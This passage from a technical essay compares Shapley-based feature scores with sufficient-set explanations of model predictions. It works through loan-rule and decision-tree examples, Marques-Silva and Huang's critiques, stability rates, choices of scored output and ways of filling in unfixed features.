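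Two further results suggest that the failures are not rare. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well scores predicted whether the output would rise with a feature and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did little better than chance. LIME and the plain gradient (the model's slope at the instance) could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did on images.

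*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) goes further, arguing that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. Grouping would help with the loan rule, although its features are independent. If the guarantor and collateral count as one feature, its Shapley value is 0.277, about twice the 0.136 for income, and it correctly ranks first. But someone has to know which features to group, and finding the group {2,3} is most of the work of finding the sufficient set.

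A sufficient set does support some conclusions about changed inputs. From {2,3}, the first applicant knows that she would get the loan whatever the values of her other features. A set with v = 0.95 supports a weaker conclusion, since the change she has in mind might be among the 5% of exceptions. For changes to the features in the set, such as losing the guarantor, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed input. One run would show her that she would still get the loan without the guarantor.

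### Checking whether the top features are stable

A good short explanation should also hold when more of the instance is revealed. In an example from Jin and colleagues, it doesn't. An image classifier classifies an image as a loggerhead sea turtle, and does the same when given only the parts that LIME selects. When three more parts of the image are added, its answer changes to "coral reef".

Jin and colleagues measure this with a stability rate. They keep the top k features, hide the rest, and record the model's prediction. They then reveal up to r of the hidden features, chosen at random from all possible additions. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same. An older, stricter definition requires the prediction to stay the same for every such addition. In one image, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same parts, but SHAP's selection was more stable when r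 was 2. Similar-looking selections can therefore differ in stability, though one image isn't enough to establish which method is generally better.

The stability rate differs from v in two ways. Computing v involves drawing the free features at random, whereas Jin and colleagues hide them and then restore their real values. Their rate also compares each new prediction with the one made from the selected features, not with the original prediction. Suppose that hiding a feature in the loan rule means treating it as unfavourable. Given only the top two features, income and the guarantor, the lender rejects the applicant. If up to one more feature is revealed, there are five equally likely possibilities, and only revealing collateral leads to acceptance. The stability rate is therefore 80%, but the stable prediction is wrong. The guarantor and collateral have a rate of 100% and give the right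 prediction, so a user should check the predicted class before the rate.

The rate is easy to estimate for any model. Jin and colleagues prove that the estimate is within ε of the true rate, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, if the number of random additions is at least

ln(2/γ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 additions, however many features the model has. Earlier methods could only certify a smoothed version of the model, which averages its predictions over many partly hidden copies of the input and is often less accurate. The new method needs no smoothing, although Jin and colleagues find that a little smoothing can make explanations more stable with a small loss of accuracy.

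The same bound applies to v, because v is also the probability of a yes-or-no result. For any set of top-ranked features, 738 random draws are therefore enough to estimate v with the same accuracy.

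## Which properties each satisfies, and whether an unneeded feature may be scored

A user might want an explanation to have properties besides stability. The table compares eight of them for a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set and for Shapley scores computed from the same-class probability v.

| Property | Subset-minimal δ-sufficient set | Shapley scores from v |
|---|---|---|
| States how often the class holds | Yes, at least δ | No |
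| Leaves out what it can do without | Yes | No, every feature gets a score |
| Only one answer | No | Yes, once v is chosen |
| Adds up to a known total | No | Yes, to 1 − v(∅) |
| Treats interchangeable features alike | No | Yes |
| Gives nothing to dummy features | Yes | Yes |
| Gives nothing to irrelevant features | Guaranteed only at δ = 1 | No |
| Shows what counts for and against the class | No | Yes |

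Most entries follow from the definitions. A δ-sufficient set guarantees a probability of at least δ, and a subset-minimal one contains no smaller δ-sufficient set. Shapley scores guarantee neither. For the first loan applicant, the two highest-scoring features give v = 0.75, and all six features have a score. However, her Shapley scores are unique, while four different sets are subset-minimal for her at δ = 0.95.

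The three credit records show the difference in symmetry. They have equal scores, but the set {1,4,5} includes two of them and omits the third. A set also has no signs, so {2,3} can't show the second applicant that her lack of a steady income, the only thing she is missing, counted against her.

A dummy feature, one that never changes the value of a set it joins, has a Shapley score of zero by axiom. It also can't appear in a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation, because removing it would leave v unchanged.

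The dispute is about irrelevant features, those in no subset-minimal sufficient set. At δ = 1 a probabilistic explanation excludes them by definition, but at lower thresholds it may include them. For example, the second applicant's credit records are all irrelevant. Fixing her guarantor and records 4 and 5 gives v = 0.75, and removing any one of the three lowers v to 0.6875 or less. At δ = 0.7, {2,4,5} is therefore a subset-minimal explanation, even though records 4 and 5 are irrelevant. Greedy deletion returns this set if it first tries to remove income, collateral and record 6, in that order. When δ is above 0.75, her subset-minimal explanations contain no irrelevant features, because every set with v above 0.75 guarantees acceptance.

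### Irrelevant features are not always dummies

The smallest example in which Shapley scores conflict with irrelevance is the rule "x1 or x2" with the instance (1, 0). Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees class 1, so {1} is the only subset-minimal sufficient set and feature 2 is irrelevant. As before, v is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 0.5 with only feature 2 fixed, and 1 whenever feature 1 is fixed.

Feature 2 lowers v by 1/4 when it comes first and changes nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value, averaged over the two orders, is −1/8. Feature 1 raises v by 1/4 when it comes first and by 1/2 when it comes second, so it scores 3/8. Feature 2's negative score is fair because x2 = 0 is evidence against class 1, even though x1 = 1 overrides it.

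In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use the same value function as the corrected scores, 1 for a sufficient set and 0 otherwise, and call it the sufficiency function. They show that a feature is irrelevant exactly when adding it never changes this function. An irrelevant feature is therefore a dummy of the sufficiency function, but not necessarily of v. In the example, adding feature 2 to the empty set lowers v from 0.75 to 0.5 but leaves the sufficiency function at 0.

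Every dummy of v is irrelevant, because a feature that never changes the probability can't raise it to 1. But an irrelevant feature often isn't a dummy. Irrelevance concerns one instance, while in a two-class model with independent binary features, a feature is a dummy of v only if the model never uses it. For example, feature 2 is irrelevant at (1, 0) but is the only feature that matters at (0, 1).

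A feature can also be relevant even if changing it alone has no effect. At (1, 1), changing x2 doesn't change the class, but x2 is relevant because fixing it is enough for class 1. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish features that never affect a model's output from those that don't affect it near a particular instance. Logical irrelevance matches neither definition, so a zero under one of these three definitions may not be a zero under another.

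### A tree that gives an irrelevant feature the largest score

In the two-feature example, the needed feature has the larger score. Marques-Silva and Huang use their four-feature decision tree to show that an unneeded feature can have a larger score than a needed one. The tree assigns class 1 only when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, which happens in three of the 16 possible cases. The instance is (0, 0, 0, 0), which is in class 0.

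Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees class 0, because class 1 requires at least one of them to be 1. Freeing any of the three breaks the guarantee. If feature 2 is free, for example, the case (0, 1, 0, 0) is possible and is in class 1. Every sufficient set must therefore contain all three, so {2,3,4} is the only subset-minimal one and feature 1 is irrelevant.

With nothing fixed, v is 13/16. Fixing feature 1 lowers it to 5/8, because all three class 1 cases are in the half where feature 1 is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 together raises v to 1. The Shapley values are again simple averages over the number of features already fixed.

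| Features already fixed | Average change in v from feature 1 | From feature 2, 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1875 | −0.0625 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.0417 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.0833 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | −0.1719 | 0.1198 |

Marques-Silva and Huang use the average output, so their scores have the opposite signs. Either way, feature 1 has the largest absolute score, although it is not needed in any explanation that guarantees the class.

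The last two rows of changes show how this happens. Features 2, 3 and 4 get almost all their credit when they come last and complete the guarantee. In earlier positions they change v little and sometimes lower it. Feature 1 has a large effect in every position except the last. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that adding a feature to a sufficient set cannot change v, so such sets contribute nothing to the feature's Shapley value. All of feature 1's score therefore comes from sets that leave the class uncertain. Marques-Silva and Huang think the formula counts some sets that it should not.

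The clash also occurs in larger models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, construct functions with any number of features from four up in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. Their construction extends the tree, giving class 1 only when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the remaining features differs from the instance. With nine remaining features instead of three, feature 1 scores −0.099 and each of the others scores 0.012.

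They also prove a lower bound on how many functions give an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one. For ten binary features, the bound is about 2²⁴⁷ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible two-class functions, so it doesn't show that such clashes are common.

### How often the clash occurs among four-feature models

Four binary features give 16 possible inputs, and there are 65,536 ways to assign two classes to them, few enough to check every one. Marques-Silva and Huang excluded the two functions that assign the same class to every input and examined the other 65,534, for a total of 1,048,544 predictions. They computed the Shapley values exactly, so SHAP's estimation error can't explain the results.

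| What happens | Functions in which it happens at least once | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The middle column counts functions with a clash in at least one of their 16 instances. The first row covers 105,184 instances across 40,448 functions, so an affected function has a clash in 2.6 of its 16 instances on average. If clashes occurred independently in 10% of instances, about 82% of functions would have at least one. The actual figure is lower because clashes cluster in certain functions.

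Someone choosing a method for many predictions from one model might reasonably care about the first figure, the share of functions, since a clash is likely to turn up somewhere. The second figure is more relevant to someone asking about a single prediction. The paper's emphasis on the first makes the problem look about six times as common as it is for a single prediction.

Even the lower figure doesn't predict what users of real models will encounter. The census gives every function equal weight, and most of them assign classes to the 16 inputs in no pattern that a trained model would be likely to learn. Real models also have more features, which might raise or lower the rate.

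### Ranking by support for the class

The following defence of Shapley scores is reconstructed from the definitions, not taken from a published reply to these critics. The tree's Shapley scores satisfy every axiom. Feature 1 isn't a dummy, because adding it changes v for seven of the eight sets it can join. By Shapley's theorem, any method that scores every irrelevant feature zero must give up an axiom or replace v. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces v, as do the corrected scores described earlier.

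The defence also relies on the signs of the scores. The scores computed from v are positive for features 2, 3 and 4 and negative for feature 1. Ranking the features from the strongest support for class 0 to the strongest opposition therefore puts 2, 3 and 4, the sufficient set, at the top. The supposed error appears only when someone ignores the signs and treats evidence against the class as a reason for it.

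Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate this reply and reject it. They argue that feature 1 has no role in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it, so the sign of its score can't mean what readers take it to mean. No minimal change to the class involves feature 1, and changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone is enough to produce class 1. But each of these changes works only if feature 1 stays at 0, because the tree assigns class 0 whenever feature 1 is 1. Feature 1's present value makes class 1 easier to reach, so a negative score for support of class 0 is appropriate.

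Clashes with equal signs are harder to defend. Suppose a lender offers two kinds of loan. The ordinary loan requires a guarantor and either a steady income or collateral. The hardship loan requires a referral from a charity and is for people who have no guarantor and lack a steady income, collateral or both. An applicant has a guarantor, a steady income, collateral and a referral, so she gets the ordinary loan. All 16 combinations of these features are equally likely, so v(∅) is 0.5625.

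| Feature | v with only this feature fixed | Shapley value of v | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0.75 | 0.318 | relevant |
| Referral | 0.75 | 0.068 | irrelevant |
| Income | 0.625 | 0.026 | relevant |
| Collateral | 0.625 | 0.026 | relevant |

Her two subset-minimal sufficient sets are the guarantor with the income and the guarantor with the collateral. The referral is in neither, since she doesn't qualify for a hardship loan. It still has the second-highest score, and all four scores are positive, so checking their signs can't correct the ranking.

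The referral has a high score because it helps when little else is known and a hardship loan is still possible. Income and collateral have low scores because either can replace the other once the guarantor is fixed. If the guarantor is unknown, fixing both income and collateral even lowers v to 0.5, because it rules out the hardship loan. A user who kept the two features with the highest scores would choose the guarantor and the referral, which give v = 0.75, although the guarantor and income would guarantee the loan.

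The hardship rule is unusual in that having more can disqualify a person, but in larger models an irrelevant feature can outscore relevant ones without such a rule. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who passes all ten document checks, and also anyone with both an income and a good credit record. An applicant passes every check and has a good record but no income. Her record is irrelevant because it can't secure the loan without an income. If each feature is favourable half the time, independently of the others, the record still scores 0.117, while each check scores only 0.092 because the ten checks share the credit for guaranteeing acceptance together.

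Each score can still be defended as a correct average of effects on v, but a signed ranking doesn't always put the needed features first. The 1.1% in the census doesn't measure how often such a ranking fails, because it includes pairs in which both scores count against the class, and a signed ranking puts some of those in the right order. It also leaves out instances in which a relevant feature scores zero or less while an irrelevant one has a positive score.

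A relevant feature can score exactly zero. In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, the class equals x2 if x1 is 1 and equals x3 if x1 is 0. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the subset-minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {2,3}, so all three features are relevant. Fixing feature 1 raises v by 1/4 if only feature 2 is already fixed, and lowers it by 1/4 if only feature 3 is. These effects cancel, so feature 1 scores 0. A user who read that score as "unimportant" would overlook a feature that one of the two sets needs. In the census, 11.90% of functions have at least one instance in which a relevant feature scores zero.

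### Trees trained on six datasets

The *Inadequacy* paper also tests trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva trained a decision tree on each of six public benchmark datasets with binary features and two classes. Each tree tests a feature at most once on any path, which makes exact Shapley values practical to compute. They then examined every possible input, treating all as equally likely.

The table gives the share of instances with each kind of clash. "Top" means the two highest-scoring features for datasets with six features and the three highest for the others. The "Top" figures cover only instances in which some relevant feature scores lower.

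| Dataset | Features | Instances | An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | An irrelevant feature is in the top | Irrelevant features are the majority of the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% | 30.9% | 1.2% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
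| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% | 0% | 0% |

The first kind of clash occurs in 995 of the 3,200 instances, or 31%. This is about three times the rate in the census, probably partly because more features give more pairs that can be out of order. The results for the top features are less alarming overall but vary widely between datasets. In three datasets no irrelevant feature reached the top, so a user who read only the first two or three scores would never have seen one. In xd6 an irrelevant feature reached the top in almost half of the instances.

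These percentages are based on ranking features by absolute score, so evidence against the class counts as an error, as in the tree example. The paper's illustration from xd6 seems to be such a case. The instance is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), in class 0. Feature 5 has the largest absolute score, followed by features 6 and 4, which are both irrelevant. Six relevant features rank below them. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that the scores would lead a person to examine the wrong features.

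A simple rule that assigns class 1 when all the features in at least one of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 are 1 reproduces this whole pattern. For this instance, feature 5 scores 0.281 in support of class 0, features 4 and 6 score −0.076 each, and the remaining six score 0.034 each. Features 4 and 6 have large negative scores because only feature 5 prevents their group from producing class 1. A signed ranking puts them below all seven relevant features. If the trained tree follows this rule, the example supports keeping the signs rather than abandoning the scores.

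The datasets are also artificial problems built from logical rules, and the trees have at most ten features. The study therefore shows that clashes occur in trained models, but it isn't good evidence of how often they occur in credit or medical models.

### Whether scoring an unneeded feature misleads people

In the *Refutation* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva give the critics' main answer, which doesn't depend on signs or frequencies. They say that an irrelevant feature is never necessary, either to keep the prediction or to change it. Any sufficient set that contains such a feature also contains a smaller sufficient set without it, and they argue, by Occam's razor, that there is no reason to prefer the larger set. In a further paper, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extend the critique to features and classes with more than two values, and show that a minimal set of feature changes that alters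 the class never includes an irrelevant feature.

This is a strong argument when someone wants to secure a decision or overturn it. If the applicant for the ordinary loan saw that her charity referral had the second-highest score, she might try to keep it, although losing it would make no difference to her. Occam's razor is a less persuasive objection to scores. It is a good reason not to list a feature as part of what guarantees the loan, but a score means that the feature changed the probability of acceptance on average, which the referral did.

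Létoffé and colleagues call scores "misleading" when they break the condition that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The tree proves that Shapley scores can mislead in this sense, but not that people draw false conclusions from them. The experiments compare scores with logical relevance and don't measure what readers believe after seeing them. That harm is plausible, since Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output, but a test with users would have to show that irrelevant features contribute to it.

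Work by Raskutti and colleagues supports part of the defence, although they aren't replying to these critics. If different definitions of irrelevance suit different questions, Shapley scores and logical relevance can disagree without either being wrong. Shapley scores concern average effects and logical relevance concerns guarantees, so the mistake is to read one as the other. The critics can fairly respond that SHAP's users are often told only that the scores measure importance. A reader could also easily assume that Štrumbelj and Kononenko's promise of a zero for features with no influence covers irrelevant features.

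Létoffé and colleagues quote a much weaker defence from other researchers, who acknowledge that some studies have found limitations in SHAP but point to its extensive use, its part in scientific discoveries and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply, rightly, that popularity can't establish rigour. They add that the most significant conclusions in publications built on SHAP should be reassessed. That seems excessive for conclusions about average effects, but reasonable wherever someone used a high score as proof that a feature was needed for a decision.

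The critics' criterion also has a consequence for probabilistic explanations. Suppose we extend the four-feature tree to eleven features. If feature 1 is 0, the class is 0 unless exactly one of the other ten features is 1. If feature 1 is 1, the class is 0 only when the other ten are all 0. Every feature of the instance is again 0, so its class is 0.

Feature 1 is still irrelevant, because fixing the ten companions guarantees the class and freeing any one of them allows the exception, whether or not feature 1 is fixed. But fixing feature 1 alone raises v from 0.496 to 0.990, since only 10 of the 1,024 combinations of the companions are exceptions. No companion raises v above 0.5 by itself. At δ = 0.95, {1} is therefore the unique smallest explanation, even though feature 1 is irrelevant. Feature 1 also has the highest Shapley score, 0.319, compared with 0.019 for each companion.

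Most people would probably find feature 1 a better explanation than a list of ten features that omits it. A 95% explanation may name a feature that isn't needed for any guarantee, so anyone who accepts such explanations can't reject Shapley scores merely for giving that kind of feature some credit. The objection still fully applies for users who require certainty, such as an engineer who must show that a safety system will respond correctly in every case.

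## How the scored output and the assumed data change both answers

The four-feature tree has two classes, so replacing its average output with the same-class probability v only reverses the signs of the scores. In models with more classes or with numerical outputs, the same replacement can change which features get a nonzero score. Létoffé and colleagues give the example of a regression tree, a decision tree that predicts a number, with two yes-or-no features. The output is 1 when x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, the output is −1/2 if x2 is 0 and 3/2 if x2 is 1.

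The instance is (1, 1), and all four cases are equally likely. Fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, so {1} is the only subset-minimal sufficient set, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

| Features fixed | Average output, e | Probability of the same output, v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 5/4 | 1/2 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |

SHAP uses the average output. Feature 1, which settles the output, raises the average by 1/4 when it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 when it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature 2, which is irrelevant, raises the average by 1/2 when it comes first and leaves it unchanged when it comes second, so its score is 1/4.

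The Shapley values of v reverse this. Feature 1 raises v by 1/2 whether it is added first or second, so it scores 1/2. Feature 2 never changes v, so it is a dummy and scores 0.

The first pair of scores still correctly explains why the output is 1/4 above average. But most people who look at this tree would ask why the output is 1, and the scores don't help answer that question.

When the output is a number, scoring "same output" requires deciding how close counts as the same. Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.5. Taken literally, this makes 3/2 the same as 1, so fixing feature 2 alone would also be sufficient and both features would score 1/8. They treat the two outputs as different, so the tolerance is probably a slip. Their 2026 paper tests for exact equality. Still, a small change in the tolerance can turn an irrelevant feature into a sufficient one.

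### Class labels that are only names

The 2026 paper by Létoffé and colleagues has a similar example with classes. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and the classes are labeled 0, 1, 4 and 7. The instance is (1, 1, 2), which is in class 1. Every case with x1 = 1 is in class 1. Of the six cases with x1 = 0, four are in class 0, one is in class 4 and one is in class 7, so feature 1 alone again determines whether a case is in class 1.

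To compute SHAP scores, Létoffé and colleagues average the labels as if they were quantities. Feature 1 then has these effects.

| Features already fixed | Average label before | After fixing feature 1 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| {2} | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| {3} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| {2,3} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes cancel exactly, so feature 1 scores 0. Feature 2 scores 0.083 and feature 3 scores −0.5, although both are irrelevant.

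If the labels are only names, these scores mean nothing. Swapping the names of classes 4 and 7 doesn't affect the instance or its class, but feature 1's score rises from 0 to 0.083, feature 2's changes sign to −0.083, and feature 3's becomes −0.417. The Shapley values of v are 1/2, 0 and 0 under either naming, because v depends only on whether a case is in the same class as the instance. Létoffé and colleagues call this property strong value independence and think every value function for explanations should have it.

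The example is a good reason not to average labels, but it is a weak argument against Shapley values because users can easily avoid the problem. A classifier usually produces a probability or a similar score for each class, and SHAP can explain the score for the predicted class. Sarpong and Commey define the output this way for models with several classes. SHAP then averages scores instead of labels such as 4 and 7.

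### Smooth models can have the same problem

In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) acknowledge that critics could call the earlier examples artificial, since many models output real numbers such as probabilities, and outputs that jump between a few values are unusual. They therefore look for Lipschitz-continuous models, whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers value this property because it limits how much a tiny disturbance can alter a prediction.

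Their model has two independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and the instance is (1, 1). The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1, whatever x2 is. The average output is 1 − α with nothing fixed, 1 + α with only feature 2 fixed, and 1 whenever feature 1 is fixed, where α is any nonzero number. By the same arithmetic as in the regression tree, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores α.

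Létoffé and colleagues also claim that such models exist however many times one wants to differentiate them, but they only sketch the construction. A polynomial is enough to prove the claim:

f(x1, x2) = 1 + 3α (x1 − 1)² [1 − 6 (x2 − 1)²].

When x1 is 1, the second term disappears and the output is 1. Both (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1)² average 1/3, so the average output is 1 + α when x2 is fixed at 1, and 1 + α(1 − 2) = 1 − α when nothing is fixed. The scores are again 0 for x1 and α for x2, and this function is infinitely differentiable.

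Shapley scores can therefore mislead even when the model is smooth. But both constructions produce a large misleading score only if the output varies a lot elsewhere. In the polynomial with α = 1/4, the output ranges from −2.75 to 1.75. In the published model, the slope in x1 reaches 1 + 28α for positive α, so a higher score for the irrelevant feature requires a steeper function. The word "pervasively" in the title also overstates the result, because the paper proves that such models exist but not that they are common.

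Changing the output also helps for the polynomial with α = 1/4. If we score the probability that the output stays within 0.1 of its present value, feature 1 scores about 0.61 and feature 2, the irrelevant one, scores about −0.02. Feature 2 still doesn't score exactly zero because fixing it at 1 makes an output close to 1 slightly less likely while feature 1 is free.

### The weighted sum, the probability and the decision

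A more ordinary choice of output for a linear model is the weighted sum it computes before assigning a class. In Subercaseaux and colleagues' thousand-feature model, the weighted sum is 1,999 for the instance and 999.5 on average. Fixing feature 1 raises its expected contribution from 500 to 1,000, so its Shapley value is 500. The 999 small features score 0.5 each, or 499.5 together, so on this scale they jointly matter almost as much as feature 1.

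The scores for the class are completely different. With nothing fixed, v is about 0.5, because class 1 requires feature 1 and almost always follows from it. Fixing feature 1 raises v to almost 1, no matter which small features are already fixed. Feature 1 therefore scores about 0.5, and the other 999 features together score less than 10⁻⁵⁰.

The choice of output matters just as much for a probabilistic explanation. Feature 1 alone is a 0.999999-sufficient set for the class. But if the user wants the weighted sum to stay within 100 of 1,999 with probability 0.95, the explanation needs more than 800 features. Each small feature left free is absent half the time, and its absence lowers the sum by 1, so only about 180 can be left free.

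An explanation of why the model chose class 1 should cite feature 1. But if a lender used the weighted sum as a credit score to set interest rates, the small features would account for half of the applicant's advantage over the average, and leaving them out would be a serious omission.

Two features can also have equal scores on one scale and different scores on another. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study this in logit and probit models, which use an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability. In a probit model, the curve is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a lender uses a probit model with two independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean of 0 and a weight of 1, and accepts an applicant when the probability is at least 0.5. The standard deviation is 2 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. The applicant has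 a value of 1 on both.

| Output scored | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.282 | 0.195 | 0.477 |
| Accept or reject | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.5 |

The two features contribute equally to the sum, so they tie on the first scale. Feature 1 scores higher on the other two scales because it varies more, so fixing it removes more uncertainty. If only feature 1 is known, feature 2 would have to be below −1 to cause a rejection, and the chance of acceptance is 0.841. If only feature 2 is known, the chance of acceptance is 0.691, because feature 1 varies more and is more likely to be low enough to cause a rejection. So at δ = 0.8, {1} is a sufficient explanation for the acceptance and {2} is not, which agrees with the scores for the decision.

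Suppose the lender adds 1 to everyone's sum, so that it accepts 67% of applicants, including one with the average value of 0 on both features. Both of her features score 0 when the scored output is the sum, because neither value moves the sum away from its average. If the decision is scored instead, the features score 0.239 and 0.089, because learning that a feature is average rules out the low values that would have led to rejection.

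Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases with the logit model to measure how often the scales conflict. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 and an average sum of 0, the sum and the decision gave a score different signs in 21.6% of cases and different most important features in 7.0%. For the sum and the probability, the rates were 6.5% and 3.5%. These rates depend heavily on the spread of the features. When the spread was very small, the S-shaped curve was almost straight over the range of the data, so scores for the sum and the probability almost always agreed. When the spread was very large, most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the probability behaved like the decision.

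They advise scoring the output that someone will actually use, so a bank should explain the decision to an applicant and the probability to an employee estimating losses. This is sensible, but scores for a decision can mislead near the threshold. In the first version of the example, an applicant whose two values are barely above 0 scores about 0.25 for each, while one whose values are barely below 0 scores about −0.25 for each. The jump is accurate, since one is accepted and the other rejected, but it may give both applicants the false impression that the decision was clear-cut.

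Users of probabilistic explanations face the same choice. Wang and colleagues look for the set with the highest expected output, which can be either a probability or its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The two can favour different sets. Suppose that fixing set S leaves the model's probability at 0.8 in every completion, while fixing T, a set of the same size, leaves it at 0.999 in half of the completions and 0.45 in the other half. S has the higher expected probability, 0.8 against about 0.72, but T has the higher expected log-odds, 3.35 against 1.39, because log-odds give great weight to near-certainty. With a threshold of 0.5, S guarantees the class and T preserves it only half the time. Searching on log-odds is therefore risky for anyone who wants an explanation that keeps the class.

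### Two ways to fill in the free features

Once the user has chosen an output, the explanation still depends on where the values of the free features come from. Sarpong and Commey describe two main options. Conditional filling draws the free features from cases that share the fixed values. Interventional filling draws them from a reference distribution, regardless of the fixed values. The two give the same value function when the features are independent, which is why the choice made no difference in the loan rule.

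The simplest example of the difference is a copied feature. A model outputs x1, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A second feature, x2, is an exact copy of x1, but the model never uses it. The instance to explain is (1, 1).

| | Conditional filling | Interventional filling |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing fixed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v({1}) | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
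| Shapley value of feature 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Single features with v = 1 | {1} and {2} | {1} only |

Under conditional filling, knowing the copy is as good as knowing the original, so the two features share the credit. The copy alone is also a complete explanation, with a same-class probability of 1. Under interventional filling, a copy fixed at 1 can occur with an original of 0, so fixing the copy doesn't help predict the output, and the copy scores 0.

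An approximate copy also causes trouble. If x2 matches x1 in 95% of cases, conditional filling gives v({2}) = 0.95 and scores of 0.275 for feature 1 and 0.225 for feature 2. A search for a 0.95-sufficient set could then return feature 2, which the model ignores.

The case for interventional filling is that an explanation of a model should describe what the model does with its inputs. Changing x2 alone would never change the output, so a score of 1/4 for x2 could lead someone to correct the wrong database column. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum took this causal view in 2020, describing feature relevance as "a causal problem" in their paper's title. A developer tracing an error needs this kind of explanation, because conditional filling would give identical scores for a model that uses x1 and a model that uses x2.

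The argument for conditional filling starts with the unrealistic inputs that interventional filling creates. No real input has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, so the model's behaviour there has no consequences. Wang and colleagues criticise SHAP, LIME and Anchors for using such inputs. Models aren't trained to behave sensibly on them, so the results can be a poor guide to how a model treats real inputs. They also cite work in which adversaries fooled these methods. For example, a dishonest developer could build a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that the explanation method generates.

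Conditional filling has a practical weakness because it requires a learned model of how the remaining features are distributed given any set of known ones. Wang and colleagues' guarantees assume this model is accurate. If it is wrong about a rare combination of features, v will be wrong too, and the user may have no way to notice.

The choice should depend on what people are supposed to learn from the explanation. The statement that 95% of applicants who share certain features would also fail is about real applicants, so it requires conditional filling. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe their explanations in these words, but they define them by filling in the free features uniformly at random, so the description is correct only if real applicants follow that distribution.

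Uniform filling can give the wrong probability for the loan rule. Suppose that half of all applicants have a guarantor, who always provides the collateral, and the other half have neither. Every applicant with a guarantor then gets the loan. With uniform filling, v({2}) is still 0.625, because half of the completions have a guarantor and no collateral. The lender would underestimate how often applicants with a guarantor get the loan and add an unnecessary second feature to the explanation.

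A third option, which Sarpong and Commey call a single-reference value, replaces the free features with fixed reference values, such as zeros or averages, instead of drawing them at random. In the loan rule, an obvious reference is an applicant with nothing in her favour. A set of features then has the value 1 if it secures the loan by itself and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values equal the corrected SHAP scores. This match depends on the rule and the reference. If the reference were an applicant with everything in her favour, every feature would score 0.

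Interventional filling and fixed references don't settle the dispute about irrelevant features. Létoffé and colleagues argue that the value functions proposed by Janzing and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi can also produce unsatisfactory scores. This is unsurprising for interventional filling, because the features in the four-feature tree are independent, so the method of filling makes no difference there.

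### When the applicants change

A same-class probability describes a model together with a distribution, so it can become false while the model stays the same. In the original loan example, half of all applicants have a guarantor. Suppose that after the lender starts using the model, only one applicant in ten has one and nothing else changes. The first loan applicant still has all six features in her favour.

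| | Guarantor: 1 in 2 | Guarantor: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing fixed | 0.4375 | 0.2875 |
| v({1,4}), income and one record | 0.8125 | 0.7625 |
| v({2,3}), guarantor and collateral | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of income | 0.153 | 0.203 |
| Shapley value of the guarantor | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Shapley value of collateral | 0.122 | 0.072 |
| Shapley value of one credit record | 0.055 | 0.073 |

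At δ = 0.8, income with one credit record was an acceptable explanation. It no longer is, because fewer applicants who miss the second credit record have a guarantor, so the lender would be wrong to keep promising 80%. The explanation {2,3} still guarantees acceptance.

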